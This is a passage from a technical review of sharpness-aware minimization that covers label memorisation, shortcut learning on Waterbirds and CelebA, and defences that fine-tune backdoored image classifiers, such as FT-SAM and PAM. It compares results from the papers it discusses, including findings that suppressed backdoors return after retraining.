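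When about 45 directions were kept in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, but the network recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. Real photographs accounted for most of the curvature in the top directions, and noise images mattered mainly in the flat ones, as the dilution argument predicts. But in the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept.

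Wrong labels on real photographs fit the argument less well. When 10% of the labels were wrong, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed to the first layer's curvature in the same ratio from the sharpest directions to the flattest. This may be because the network still uses the same early features for a tabby labelled "dog" as for other cats. Keeping the most curved directions across all the layers favoured the correct labels when Bernstein and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images, but not when they used the full training data.

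They also removed the sharpest directions of single images. For mislabelled photographs, this restored the true label more often than it preserved the wrong one. Yet removing nine such directions left 99.8% of the mislabelled set with its wrong labels. These results support the idea of private directions. The noise images shared more with each other. Removing nine directions of one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole noise set to 75.6%, with almost no effect on real photographs.

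### What would a penalty during training respond to?

Merullo and colleagues edit the model after training, deleting flat directions and keeping curved ones. A sharpness penalty such as SAM is applied during training and is meant to flatten the curved directions, so the edit's success is not evidence that SAM reduces memorisation.

The dilution argument does suggest how the number of examples behind each perturbation could matter. These are the curvatures in the earlier example:

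| Loss used for the perturbation | Private direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 10,000 examples | 0.005 | 1 |
| Average over a batch of 100 that includes the memorised example | 0.5 | 1 |
| The memorised example alone (per-example SAM) | 50 | 1 |

A penalty on the average loss would act almost entirely on the shared direction, while per-example SAM would act mainly on the private direction when it reached the memorised example. With batches of 100, that example appears in only one batch in 100, but in Luo and colleagues' formula for simplified SAM, the average penalty on a slope that only one example has is still about 100 times as large as with the full training set. With per-example SAM, it is about 10,000 times as large. Wen and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since the trace that SAM lowers with a batch of one includes all the private directions.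 Their proofs rely on an alignment between gradient and curvature that may not hold for batch sizes between one example and the whole training set.

This is an inference from the arithmetic and the theory. None of these studies trained networks with different group sizes and measured whether the private directions became flatter. Per-example SAM did better in Baek and colleagues' linear experiment, which is consistent with this inference, but they attribute the advantage to the weight each example receives. Ordinary SAM also gave large gains in deep networks trained with wrong labels, so such gains don't require a separate perturbation for every example.

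Even if per-example SAM does flatten private directions, it won't necessarily make the network forget anything. Greater confidence also lowers curvature, so penalising a memorised example's sharpness could make the network fit that example more confidently.

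## Does a sharpness penalty reduce reliance on shortcuts?

A shortcut gives the right answer on most training examples, so a penalty that slows memorisation won't necessarily reduce reliance on it. In experiments, SAM can improve a network's representation of the intended feature, but it can also improve its representation of the shortcut. Better representation of the intended feature doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies less on the shortcut when making decisions.

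### Simplicity bias

The standard example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. In most training images the background matches the bird, so a network can do well using only the background. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the training task allows this shortcut, because the network receives only images and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a water bird.

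Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn the easiest features that predict the label. But according to the survey, networks also tend to learn a shortcut when the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut, and they sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier to learn.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for a linear model. Each input consists of two numbers, βc·y and βs·a. Here y is the correct label (+1 or −1), a is the value of the shortcut (also +1 or −1), and βc and βs are the strengths of the two features. If a agrees with y in a share α of the examples, training favours the shortcut when

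βs(2α − 1) > βc.

The two sides are the rates at which the two weights first grow from zero. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images and is twice as strong a feature (βs = 2 and βc = 1). The weight on the background then first grows at rate 1.8 and the weight on the bird at rate 1. After the first step, a bird on the wrong background gets a score proportional to 1 × 1 − 2 × 1.8 = −2.6, so the model misclassifies it. If the features were equally strong, the score would be proportional to 0.1 and the model would classify the bird correctly. In this linear example, long enough training would correct the error, because only the intended feature predicts the label in every image.

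### How a shortcut holds back the intended feature

A non-linear network may not correct the error in time. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a two-layer ReLU network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The labels follow the same exclusive or (XOR) rule as in Wen and colleagues' toy task. Each label depends on whether the first two of d numbers differ, and neither number alone gives any information about it. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples, which form the minority group.

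At first, the weights on both features can grow exponentially, but the shortcut's head start is larger by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 with 10,000 input numbers. The network soon predicts from the shortcut alone. Because the shortcut is right on the majority examples, their gradients shrink as the network becomes more confident, and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. For large d, by the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority.

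The theorem applies only if the minority's share shrinks towards zero as d grows. When the share is fixed, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence roughly matches how often the shortcut is right. In simulations with d = 100, some units then learned XOR, and with a large enough minority the network classified both groups correctly. It still kept the shortcut in other units. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at a rate of

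2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so the network learns the intended rule more than four times as slowly at 1%.

### Measuring reliance

A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still have high average accuracy. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and report the lowest accuracy of any group, called the *worst-group accuracy*. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses the equivalent worst-group error and notes that ordinary training does poorly on it. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) also subtracts worst-group accuracy from average accuracy to measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut.

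If 95% of images have a matching background, a classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, a gap of 95 points.

### SAM makes the features easier to read

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) is the most direct study of SAM and shortcuts. It tests how well each of two features can be read from a trained network, not how much the network relies on a shortcut. Springer et al. kept the network's internal representation and trained a new last layer, called a probe, on a small balanced dataset in which the two features were unrelated. They then measured the probe's errors on balanced test images.

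Two of their datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, have a clear shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network had to predict whether hair was blond or dark, and gender was correlated with the answer. For both datasets, they used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of pictures joined together, one of a handwritten digit and the other a CIFAR photograph or a picture of clothing. In the CIFAR pairs, both pictures predicted the label perfectly, so neither was a shortcut by itself.

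The table gives the average probe errors over four random seeds, for SGD and then SAM.

| Dataset | Easier feature | Error | Harder feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9% → 8.7% | Gender (shortcut) | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11.7% → 7.8% | Background (shortcut) | 21.8% → 19.7% |
| Digit and photograph | Digit | 0.1% → 0.1% | Photograph | 12.7% → 10.2% |
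| Digit and clothing | Digit | 5.8% → 0.3% | Clothing | 11.6% → 10.5% |

SAM's average error was no higher than SGD's in any row, but some of the differences are uncertain. For the background in Waterbirds, SAM's average error was only 2.1 points lower, with a standard deviation across seeds of 1.0 point for SGD and 2.0 points for SAM.

Springer and colleagues call a feature "easy" if SGD's probe error on it is lower than on the other feature. By this definition, the shortcut was the harder feature in both CelebA and Waterbirds, the reverse of the usual account of simplicity bias. One reason may be that the training labels in Waterbirds always match the bird but only usually match the background, so training more consistently rewards a good representation of the bird.

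SAM also did not always make the two features more equal. The gap between their probe errors fell from 10.0 to 6.4 points on CelebA but rose from 10.1 to 11.9 on Waterbirds. The results support a general improvement in the features more clearly than a better balance between them.

### A readable feature may not affect the decision

Suppose a network represents both the bird and the background perfectly, each as +1 for water and −1 for land, and its last layer calculates

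score = 1 × bird + 3 × background.

A water bird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a land bird. The network depends mainly on the shortcut, even though a probe could decode either feature without error. If we retrain the last layer on balanced data, it can give the background a weight of zero and classify every bird correctly.

SAM's lower probe errors are therefore useful if someone will retrain the last layer. On Waterbirds, a retrained layer would correctly classify about 92% of the balanced test images with SAM's features and 88% with SGD's. The results don't show that the original classifier stopped using the background. Springer and colleagues say the probe errors measure how well the network captures a feature, regardless of how much the final classifier relies on it.

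They report average test error for the original classifiers, weighted to match the mix of groups in the training data, but not worst-group accuracy. SAM lowered the average error from 5.2% to 4.6% on Waterbirds and from 4.7% to 4.3% on CelebA. These averages are a poor measure of error on the minority groups. If 5% of the images have the wrong background, a network with an average error of 4.6% could misclassify anywhere from none to 92% of them.

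Retraining the last layer works well without SAM. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained it on data with equal numbers of examples from each group and reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. They still reached 88.7% on Waterbirds when the features came from a network trained only on ImageNet. So a network can learn a usable representation of the bird without SAM or any training on Waterbirds.

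Balanced data is hard to get because someone has to know what the shortcut is and label it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, note that this labelling is expensive and may be impossible for shortcuts that people can't see, such as patterns in an image's frequencies. Their method works without these labels. It looks for groups of similar images in a trained network's features, then extracts a smaller network that relies less on what the images in each group share. SAM doesn't need the labels either, but it can't identify which of two predictive features is the intended one.

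### Why SAM can learn the harder feature

Springer and colleagues studied the cause in a toy problem with four input numbers. The first two form an easy feature, for which a straight line separates the classes. The other two form a hard feature, for which each class lies on its own arm of a spiral. Either feature is enough to determine the label. The network converts them into separate outputs, Φeasy and Φhard, and combines these in its last layer:

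score = veasy·Φeasy + vhard·Φhard.

SGD learned the linear feature well but the spiral badly. A simplified SAM that perturbs only the two last-layer weights learned both, and its representation of the spiral improved as the perturbation radius increased. The benefit shrank with very large batches.

For example, suppose both last-layer weights are 1 and an output is positive if it supports the correct class. Image A has an easy output of 4 and a hard output of −1, so its score is 3. Image B has 1 for both, so its score is 2. With the logistic loss, SGD weights A by σ(−3) = 0.047 and B by σ(−2) = 0.119, so B has more influence on the update.

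To increase the loss, SAM's uphill move mainly reduces the weight on the easy feature, because the network gets most of its correct answers from it. With ρ = 0.5, the last-layer weights become about 0.51 and 0.89. This has two effects:

- **The examples count more evenly.** The weight of A rises to 0.24 and that of B to 0.20. A is an example that the hard feature still gets wrong, so the network now has more reason to improve that feature.
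- **The network learns the easy feature more slowly.** The update for each feature is multiplied by its last-layer weight. This roughly halves the step for the easy feature but shortens the step for the hard one by only 11%.

Springer and colleagues trained networks with one of these effects at a time. Each effect alone improved the representation of the spiral by a similar amount, and the two together matched simplified SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM weights examples more evenly. They couldn't check the second effect there, because an ordinary network doesn't keep its features separate.

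The two effects would counteract the process in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, where the shortcut grows too fast and examples it already explains stop contributing. But this would reduce reliance on the shortcut only if the shortcut is the easier feature to learn. If it is the harder one, as in CelebA and Waterbirds, the same effects help the network learn it.

The toy problem also contains no examples on which the features disagree. Suppose a batch has 19 images with outputs of 4 for the background and 1 for the bird, and one image with outputs of −4 and 1. The exception dominates the loss, and SAM's uphill move now *raises* the weight on the background from 1 to about 1.5. So we can't infer from the toy problem how SAM treats the exceptions that might correct a shortcut.

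### Does SAM prefer simpler features?

Some theory points the other way. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, argue that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. Their analysis asks which minima the weights can settle in. Gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable at a minimum if any curvature exceeds 2/η. In their simplified SAM, a curvature of h acts like

h + c·h²,

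where c is the perturbation radius divided by the length of the gradient, which they treat as fixed. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If c = 0.05, a curvature of 15 acts like 26.25, so SAM leaves a minimum where gradient descent could have stayed.

With small batches, stability also depends on whether the losses on different examples curve in the same directions. Chang and Khanna conclude that SAM steers training away from solutions that treat individual examples separately and towards features that many examples share. A background that matches the label in 95% of the images is such a feature, so by this reasoning SAM might increase reliance on a shortcut.

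The theory hasn't established this, however. The synthetic task has no shortcut, and the network either learns a general rule or memorises each example. Even there, the conclusion that a network trained with SAM is unlikely to memorise conflicts with Wen and colleagues' result for the same task and the same type of network with a bias. Chang and Khanna also cite Springer and colleagues in support, although that study argues that SAM counteracts simplicity bias.

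Experiments provide better evidence that SAM makes a network's internal features less varied. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, counted how many independent directions account for 99% of the variation in a layer's activations. In one vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAM reduced this number from 412 to 346 halfway through the network and from 680 to 617 at the end. Most of the other networks showed the same pattern. The one exception was a point in an MLP-Mixer, another type of image network, where the number rose from 301 to 477.

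SAM could reduce the number of directions without removing useful features. Bird type and background, for example, could fit into two directions, so SAM could remove hundreds of others and still make both features easier to read. The count depends on how much the activations vary, while a probe tests whether a particular feature is present. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that the number of directions kept falling as the perturbation radius grew, even after test error had begun to rise. Forcing the features into fewer directions didn't improve generalisation by itself in their experiments.

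### Weak features first, strong ones later

The features SAM favours can also change during training. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied linear networks in which each input number is multiplied by one weight per layer. With one layer, SAM ends up favouring the same features as gradient descent. With two layers, it can start with the weaker features, meaning those with smaller input numbers, and move on to the stronger ones later. A weak feature in this sense isn't necessarily hard to learn or the intended one.

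For a single training example, the network's coefficient on a feature of size μ grows at a relative rate of

2μ(1 − ρμ/n),

where n is a measure of the slope that increases with the size of the weights. Without SAM, the rate is 2μ, so the strongest feature always grows fastest. With ρ = 1 and features of sizes 1 and 2, the rates are as follows:

| | Weak feature | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 4 |
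| SAM, n = 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| SAM, n = 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The order in which the features grow depends on the size of the initial weights. If they are large, the strong feature grows fastest from the start, and if they are too small, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the network never fits the data. At intermediate sizes, the weak feature can temporarily become more than ten times as important as the strong one. If training continues until the loss vanishes and the direction of the coefficients settles, SAM reaches the same solution as gradient descent.

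In this model, SAM would therefore delay but not prevent the learning of a strong shortcut, much as it delays fitting wrong labels. A weak shortcut could instead gain an early advantage. Moon and colleagues found a hint of this in an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, where training with SAM led to relatively more emphasis on the background than gradient descent did.

### New kinds of image

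A broader test is domain generalisation, which is whether a network trained on some kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, also works on another, such as sketches. Cha and colleagues designed SWAD (2021) to find flat minima for this purpose, and Springer and colleagues cite it among a few earlier studies that found benefits outside the training distribution.

Their own experiments used three datasets from DomainBed, a collection of tests for domain generalisation. They trained each network on all but one kind of image and then trained a probe on labelled images of the missing kind. VLCS combines photographs from four sources, and the probe's accuracy on each was:

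| Left-out source | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| LabelMe | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| SUN09 | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| VOC2007 | 81.2% | 83.0% |

SAM's average gain was 1.5 points. In the PACS dataset, it gained 2.4 points on cartoons, 1.5 on sketches and 0.9 on photographs. In OfficeHome, it gained 2.9 points on clip art and 0.7 on real-world photographs. Springer and colleagues don't give the variation between runs for these tests, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

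The probe learned from labelled images of the new kind, which a network doesn't get in ordinary domain generalisation. Like the probes on Waterbirds, it could ignore a feature that was no longer useful, while the original last layer would have kept using it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues didn't use such probes in their comparison, and found that flatness didn't reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

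## Does fine-tuning on clean data with a sharpness penalty remove a planted trigger?

Fine-tuning on clean data with a sharpness penalty can cut a trigger's attack success rate from over 95% to about 2.5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the trigger working. But when researchers retrained these networks on a handful of trigger examples, most of the backdoor came back within five passes through the data. Networks that had never had the backdoor barely learned it from the same examples, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the trigger is gone.

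### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

Suppose a company downloads an image classifier and suspects that somebody planted a trigger in it. The company doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which class it makes the classifier predict. It has some clean images suited to the classifier's task, but too few to train a new classifier. It wants to lower the attack success rate without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

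The simplest approach is to continue training on the clean images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a trigger in 10% of the images. The attack, called Blended, faintly mixes a cartoon picture into a photograph. After 100 passes through 2,500 clean images, the attack success rate had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

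One reason is that the network already fits the clean images, and examples it classifies confidently have little influence on the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients in the last convolutional layer were very small for all 512 units. The gradients were no larger for the units that respond most to the trigger, and the weights hardly changed.

Clean images also contain no evidence against the trigger. In a linear model with a separate weight for the trigger, the trigger feature is zero in every clean image, so the gradient for that weight is zero. Only weight decay would shrink the weight, by about 1% over 1,000 training steps with the learning rate, momentum and weight decay in these experiments.

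In a deep network, the trigger and ordinary features share weights, so fine-tuning on clean images can also change the weights the trigger depends on. This probably explains why ordinary fine-tuning works well against some attacks. For example, it reduced the success rate of WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, from 98.9% to 1.3%.

### How FT-SAM works

To find a more reliable way to disrupt the trigger, Zhu and colleagues compared each unit's activation on clean images with its activation on the same images with the trigger added. Units whose activation changed more tended to have a larger weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a unit's weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large weights let the trigger's signal override the ordinary features.

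Their method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the network with adaptive SAM, which perturbs large weights more than small ones. For each batch of clean images, let g be the gradient and T the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. FT-SAM calculates

ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖,

and then updates the weights as ordinary SAM does.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, 2.0 and 0.2, with equal gradients. T² multiplies the gradients by 4 and 0.04, so the larger weight moves 100 times as far. With ρ = 0.1, the weights move by about 0.2 and 0.002, or 10% and 1% of their respective values. Ordinary SAM with the same radius would move both weights by about 0.07.

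The lasting change to the weights depends on the gradient at w + ε. If the perturbation lowers the network's confidence in a clean image's correct label from 99.9% to 95%, the probability it gives to wrong answers rises fiftyfold. The image's gradient grows by the same factor, apart from any change in how steeply the outputs vary with the weights. Clean images that had almost no influence can then move the weights again. Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients were much larger with FT-SAM than with ordinary fine-tuning, and largest in the units that respond most to the trigger.

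FT-SAM can still weaken a trigger only if the trigger shares weights with clean features. In the linear model with a separate trigger weight, the gradient for that weight on clean data stays zero after any perturbation, so FT-SAM would leave the trigger as strong as ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Results against ten attacks

The main experiment used PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with 2,500 clean images (5% of the CIFAR-10 training set) and ρ = 2. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for six of the ten attacks.

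| Attack | Trigger | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | White square in a corner | 93.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 98.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Input-aware | Pattern that varies with the image | 98.4 | 65.9 | 1.1 |
| Blended | Faint cartoon picture | 97.7 | 82.2 | 4.9 |
| SSBA | Hidden pattern specific to each image | 97.1 | 90.0 | 2.8 |
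| LF | Low-frequency pattern | 99.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| Average of all ten | | 95.7 | 38.8 | 2.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate of five of the ten attacks to below 11% but left three above 80%, so its average is misleading. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which result to expect. FT-SAM reduced the success rate of all ten to below 5%.

Average accuracy on clean test images was 91.2% before fine-tuning, 91.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.1% after FT-SAM. i-BAU, which searches for input changes that act like a trigger and trains the network to resist them, came closest to FT-SAM on attack success, at 5.7%, but its accuracy was only 88.2%. The preprint and the ICCV version give the same figures for this experiment.

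FT-SAM also worked on two other datasets, Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. These are averages over eight attacks, in per cent:

| Dataset and measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, accuracy | 56.4 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, attack success | 89.6 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| GTSRB, accuracy | 97.4 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
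| GTSRB, attack success | 97.7 | 62.4 | 0.6 |

FT-SAM lowered accuracy by about four points on Tiny ImageNet. After FT-SAM, the average attack success rate on VGG19-BN, an older type of image classifier, was 2.8% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.5% on GTSRB.

Zhu and colleagues also planted the triggers in smaller shares of the CIFAR-10 training images. FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate to 3.9% when 5% of the images carried a trigger and to 3.2% when 1% did. We can't compare the 1% result with ordinary fine-tuning, because the preprint lists the same ordinary fine-tuning results at both rates for all ten attacks, to the second decimal place, which is almost certainly a copying error.

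### How much clean data, and what radius?

FT-SAM needs surprisingly little clean data. The averages below come from the published CIFAR-10 results for the ten attacks.

| Clean images | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, FT-SAM | Accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| 2,500 | 38.8% | 2.5% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 48.3% | 2.2% | 90.4% |

With 500 images, FT-SAM loses nearly two points of accuracy but suppresses the triggers equally well. Extra data doesn't consistently help ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, an attack called Trojan still had a success rate of 35.5% with 2,500 images and 99.6% with 5,000.

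Zhu and colleagues varied ρ from 1 to 8 for four of the attacks. Small values sometimes left part of the backdoor in place, especially with Blended and LF, but a wide range of larger values worked. They used ρ = 2 for the main CIFAR-10 experiment and ρ = 8 for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB. A defender would have to choose ρ without knowing the attack success rate, since measuring it requires the trigger. The defender could use accuracy on clean images to detect when ρ is too large, but not when it is too small.

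FT-SAM can also replace ordinary fine-tuning in other defences. Fine-pruning, for example, removes units that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. CLA, an attack that leaves the labels correct, still succeeded 78.7% of the time after fine-pruning. Using FT-SAM for the second step lowered this rate to 33.8%, but FT-SAM without any pruning lowered it to 3.5%.

### What later tests found

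Later studies support the finding of low attack success rates on small images but suggest that the method is less dependable elsewhere. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), FT-SAM's default settings reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet200 to 46.5%, so the researchers shortened training to 25 passes. They also found that FT-SAM usually converged within 20 passes on CIFAR-10, so the original 100 may be unnecessary.

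The choice of clean images also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested FT-SAM and six other defences with several kinds of clean data. Images from the network's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the trigger working. New images could help ordinary fine-tuning remove the Blended trigger. But when the new images differed much from the training images, as synthetic images or photographs from another collection do, methods based on fine-tuning often made the network noticeably less accurate. The study isn't a fully independent check of FT-SAM, because Shaokui Wei also worked on that method.

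The original FT-SAM experiments used only small images, and the wider literature has the same weakness. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. In their own experiments, a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the test conditions. They also note that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know which defence to expect. Such an attacker might try to keep the trigger out of the large weights that FT-SAM perturbs most.

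### Is the trigger gone or only silent?

A network could stop responding to a trigger but retain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by measuring how easily the network relearns the trigger. If the backdoor is gone, the network should learn the trigger no faster than one that was never backdoored.

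They applied five defences to backdoored networks: FT-SAM, i-BAU, the pruning method ANP, the fine-tuning method FST, and BTI, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains against it. They then retrained each network for five passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. These were all clean except for five trigger examples for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, an attack that leaves the labels correct.

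Min and colleagues compared these networks with two controls. One was trained without any trigger. The other had a backdoor that they removed by fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. They call this exact purification, and a defender would need to know the trigger to do it.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 before and after retraining. The attacker had put triggers in 5% of the original training images.

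| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |

Retraining brought the backdoor back after FT-SAM, raising the average attack success rate from 3.0% to 87%, compared with 2.7% for the network that had never had a backdoor. The other four defences did no better overall, with averages between 84% and 98% after retraining.

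The recovery was weaker in some other settings. In a DenseNet-161, another type of image classifier, the attack success rate after FT-SAM and retraining was 100% for BadNets but only 36% for SSBA and 12% for LC. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the rate was at least 77% for every attack tested, though the retraining sets for these datasets contained between 10 and 35 trigger examples. Networks that had never had a backdoor stayed below 3% on either dataset.

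Min and colleagues chose the number of trigger examples to make the contrast visible between treated networks and networks that had never had the backdoor. They note that even ten BadNets examples would substantially raise the attack success rate of a network of the second kind. The test shows that treated networks relearn the backdoor from fewer examples, but the size of the gap depends on the number used.

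They also ran FT-SAM with a radius of 1 for 20 passes on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 2 for 100 passes. The larger radius and extra passes might make the model resist retraining better. At the weaker settings, FT-SAM failed to remove the Blended attack at all when only 1% of the training images carried the trigger, although Zhu and colleagues had reduced a different version of that attack to 4.6%. The name Li Shen appears on both papers, so the two groups may overlap.

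We can't tell from rapid relearning exactly what remains in the network. It may still have units that detect the trigger but no longer affect its answer, or a weakened link between the trigger and the target class. Either would help it relearn the trigger quickly. If the company fine-tunes the network again on new data, an attacker would need to slip only a few trigger examples into that data to restore the attack. If nobody changes the weights, the low attack success rate is still an improvement.

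### Moving further from the backdoor

Min and colleagues traced the rapid relearning to how close the treated weights were to the backdoored ones. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W₁ the weights after treatment. They measured the attack success rate at

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

where t = 1 gives the treated network and t = 0 the backdoored one. For the ordinary defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% somewhere beyond the halfway point back to W₀. After exact purification, it remained at 2% or less until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored weights.

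Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the network further away. It trains on clean images together with images that carry a trigger reconstructed by BTI and have the correct labels. At each step, PAM moves the weights temporarily towards W₀, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the current weights W:

W ← W − η∇L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖).

This has the same form as SAM, except that the temporary step moves the weights towards the backdoored network instead of in the direction that increases the loss. Updating with the gradient from that point discourages behaviour that might return if the weights drifted back.

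On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAM reduced the average attack success rate for the four attacks to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% before retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate after retraining was 7.5%, the rate for SSBA was 14.3%, and accuracy fell by nearly five points.

These results may be optimistic, because Min and colleagues used different step sizes for different attacks on CIFAR-10, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for. They suggest increasing the step size as far as possible while keeping clean accuracy above a chosen threshold, such as 92%. Against the Blended attack, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the attack success rate after retraining from 33.3% to 2.7% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

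SAM with the reconstructed triggers doesn't protect as well as PAM. When Min and colleagues combined SAM with BTI, the attack success rate after retraining was between 92% and 100% for all four attacks. PAM used triggers from the same reconstruction method, so its advantage probably comes from probing towards the backdoored weights.

### Does flatness explain FT-SAM's success?

According to one explanation, backdoored networks lie in sharp minima, and moving them to flatter ones removes the trigger. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace were larger in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and that successful fine-tuning lowered the curvature. The researchers conjecture that the sharpness comes from having to learn two different kinds of data. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*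 (2024) bases another defence on the same idea but acknowledges that the defence has no theoretical guarantee of removing a backdoor.

The link with flatness doesn't establish a cause. Fine-tuning can make a network more confident about clean images, which lowers curvature whether or not the trigger still works. Zhu and colleagues don't report curvature for FT-SAM, but they show that it reduced weight norms, especially in units that responded strongly to the trigger. This fits their explanation that shrinking large weights weakens the backdoor.

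Two of their experiments help distinguish between the explanations. In one, they used SAM without the adaptive scaling. In the other, they replaced SAM with ordinary fine-tuning plus a penalty γ‖w‖² on the size of the weights. The averages below cover the six CIFAR-10 attacks on which they tested all these methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 93.1% | 97.7% |
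| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.2% | 61.5% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.001 | 92.5% | 44.2% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.005 | 91.7% | 12.2% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.01 | 89.9% | 6.5% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.05 | 39.3% | 6.2% |
| SAM without adaptive scaling | 91.2% | 5.3% |
| FT-SAM | 92.4% | 3.1% |

A weight penalty can remove most of the trigger's effect without SAM's uphill step or any search for flat minima. Shrinking weights is therefore a better-supported explanation than flatness, but it is incomplete, because FT-SAM suppresses the triggers further and keeps more accuracy. FT-SAM's adaptive scaling helps, but SAM already works well without it. This doesn't rule out a special role for large weights, because Zhu and colleagues found that even ordinary SAM tends to perturb units with large weights more.

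Another possibility is that any method that moves the weights far enough from their backdoored values will disrupt the trigger. SAM does this by increasing the gradients, and a weight penalty can do it too. Wei and colleagues suggest that new images help ordinary fine-tuning because they move the weights further from where they started. FT-SAM may simply move the weights with less damage to the features that the network needs for clean images.

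A more direct test would be to run FT-SAM but restore each unit's original weight norm after every step. If the attack success rate still fell, shrinking the weights couldn't be the main cause. Measuring curvature in the same runs would show whether flatness predicts the trigger's removal better than weight shrinkage does.

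## What happens when the trigger examples are in the training data?

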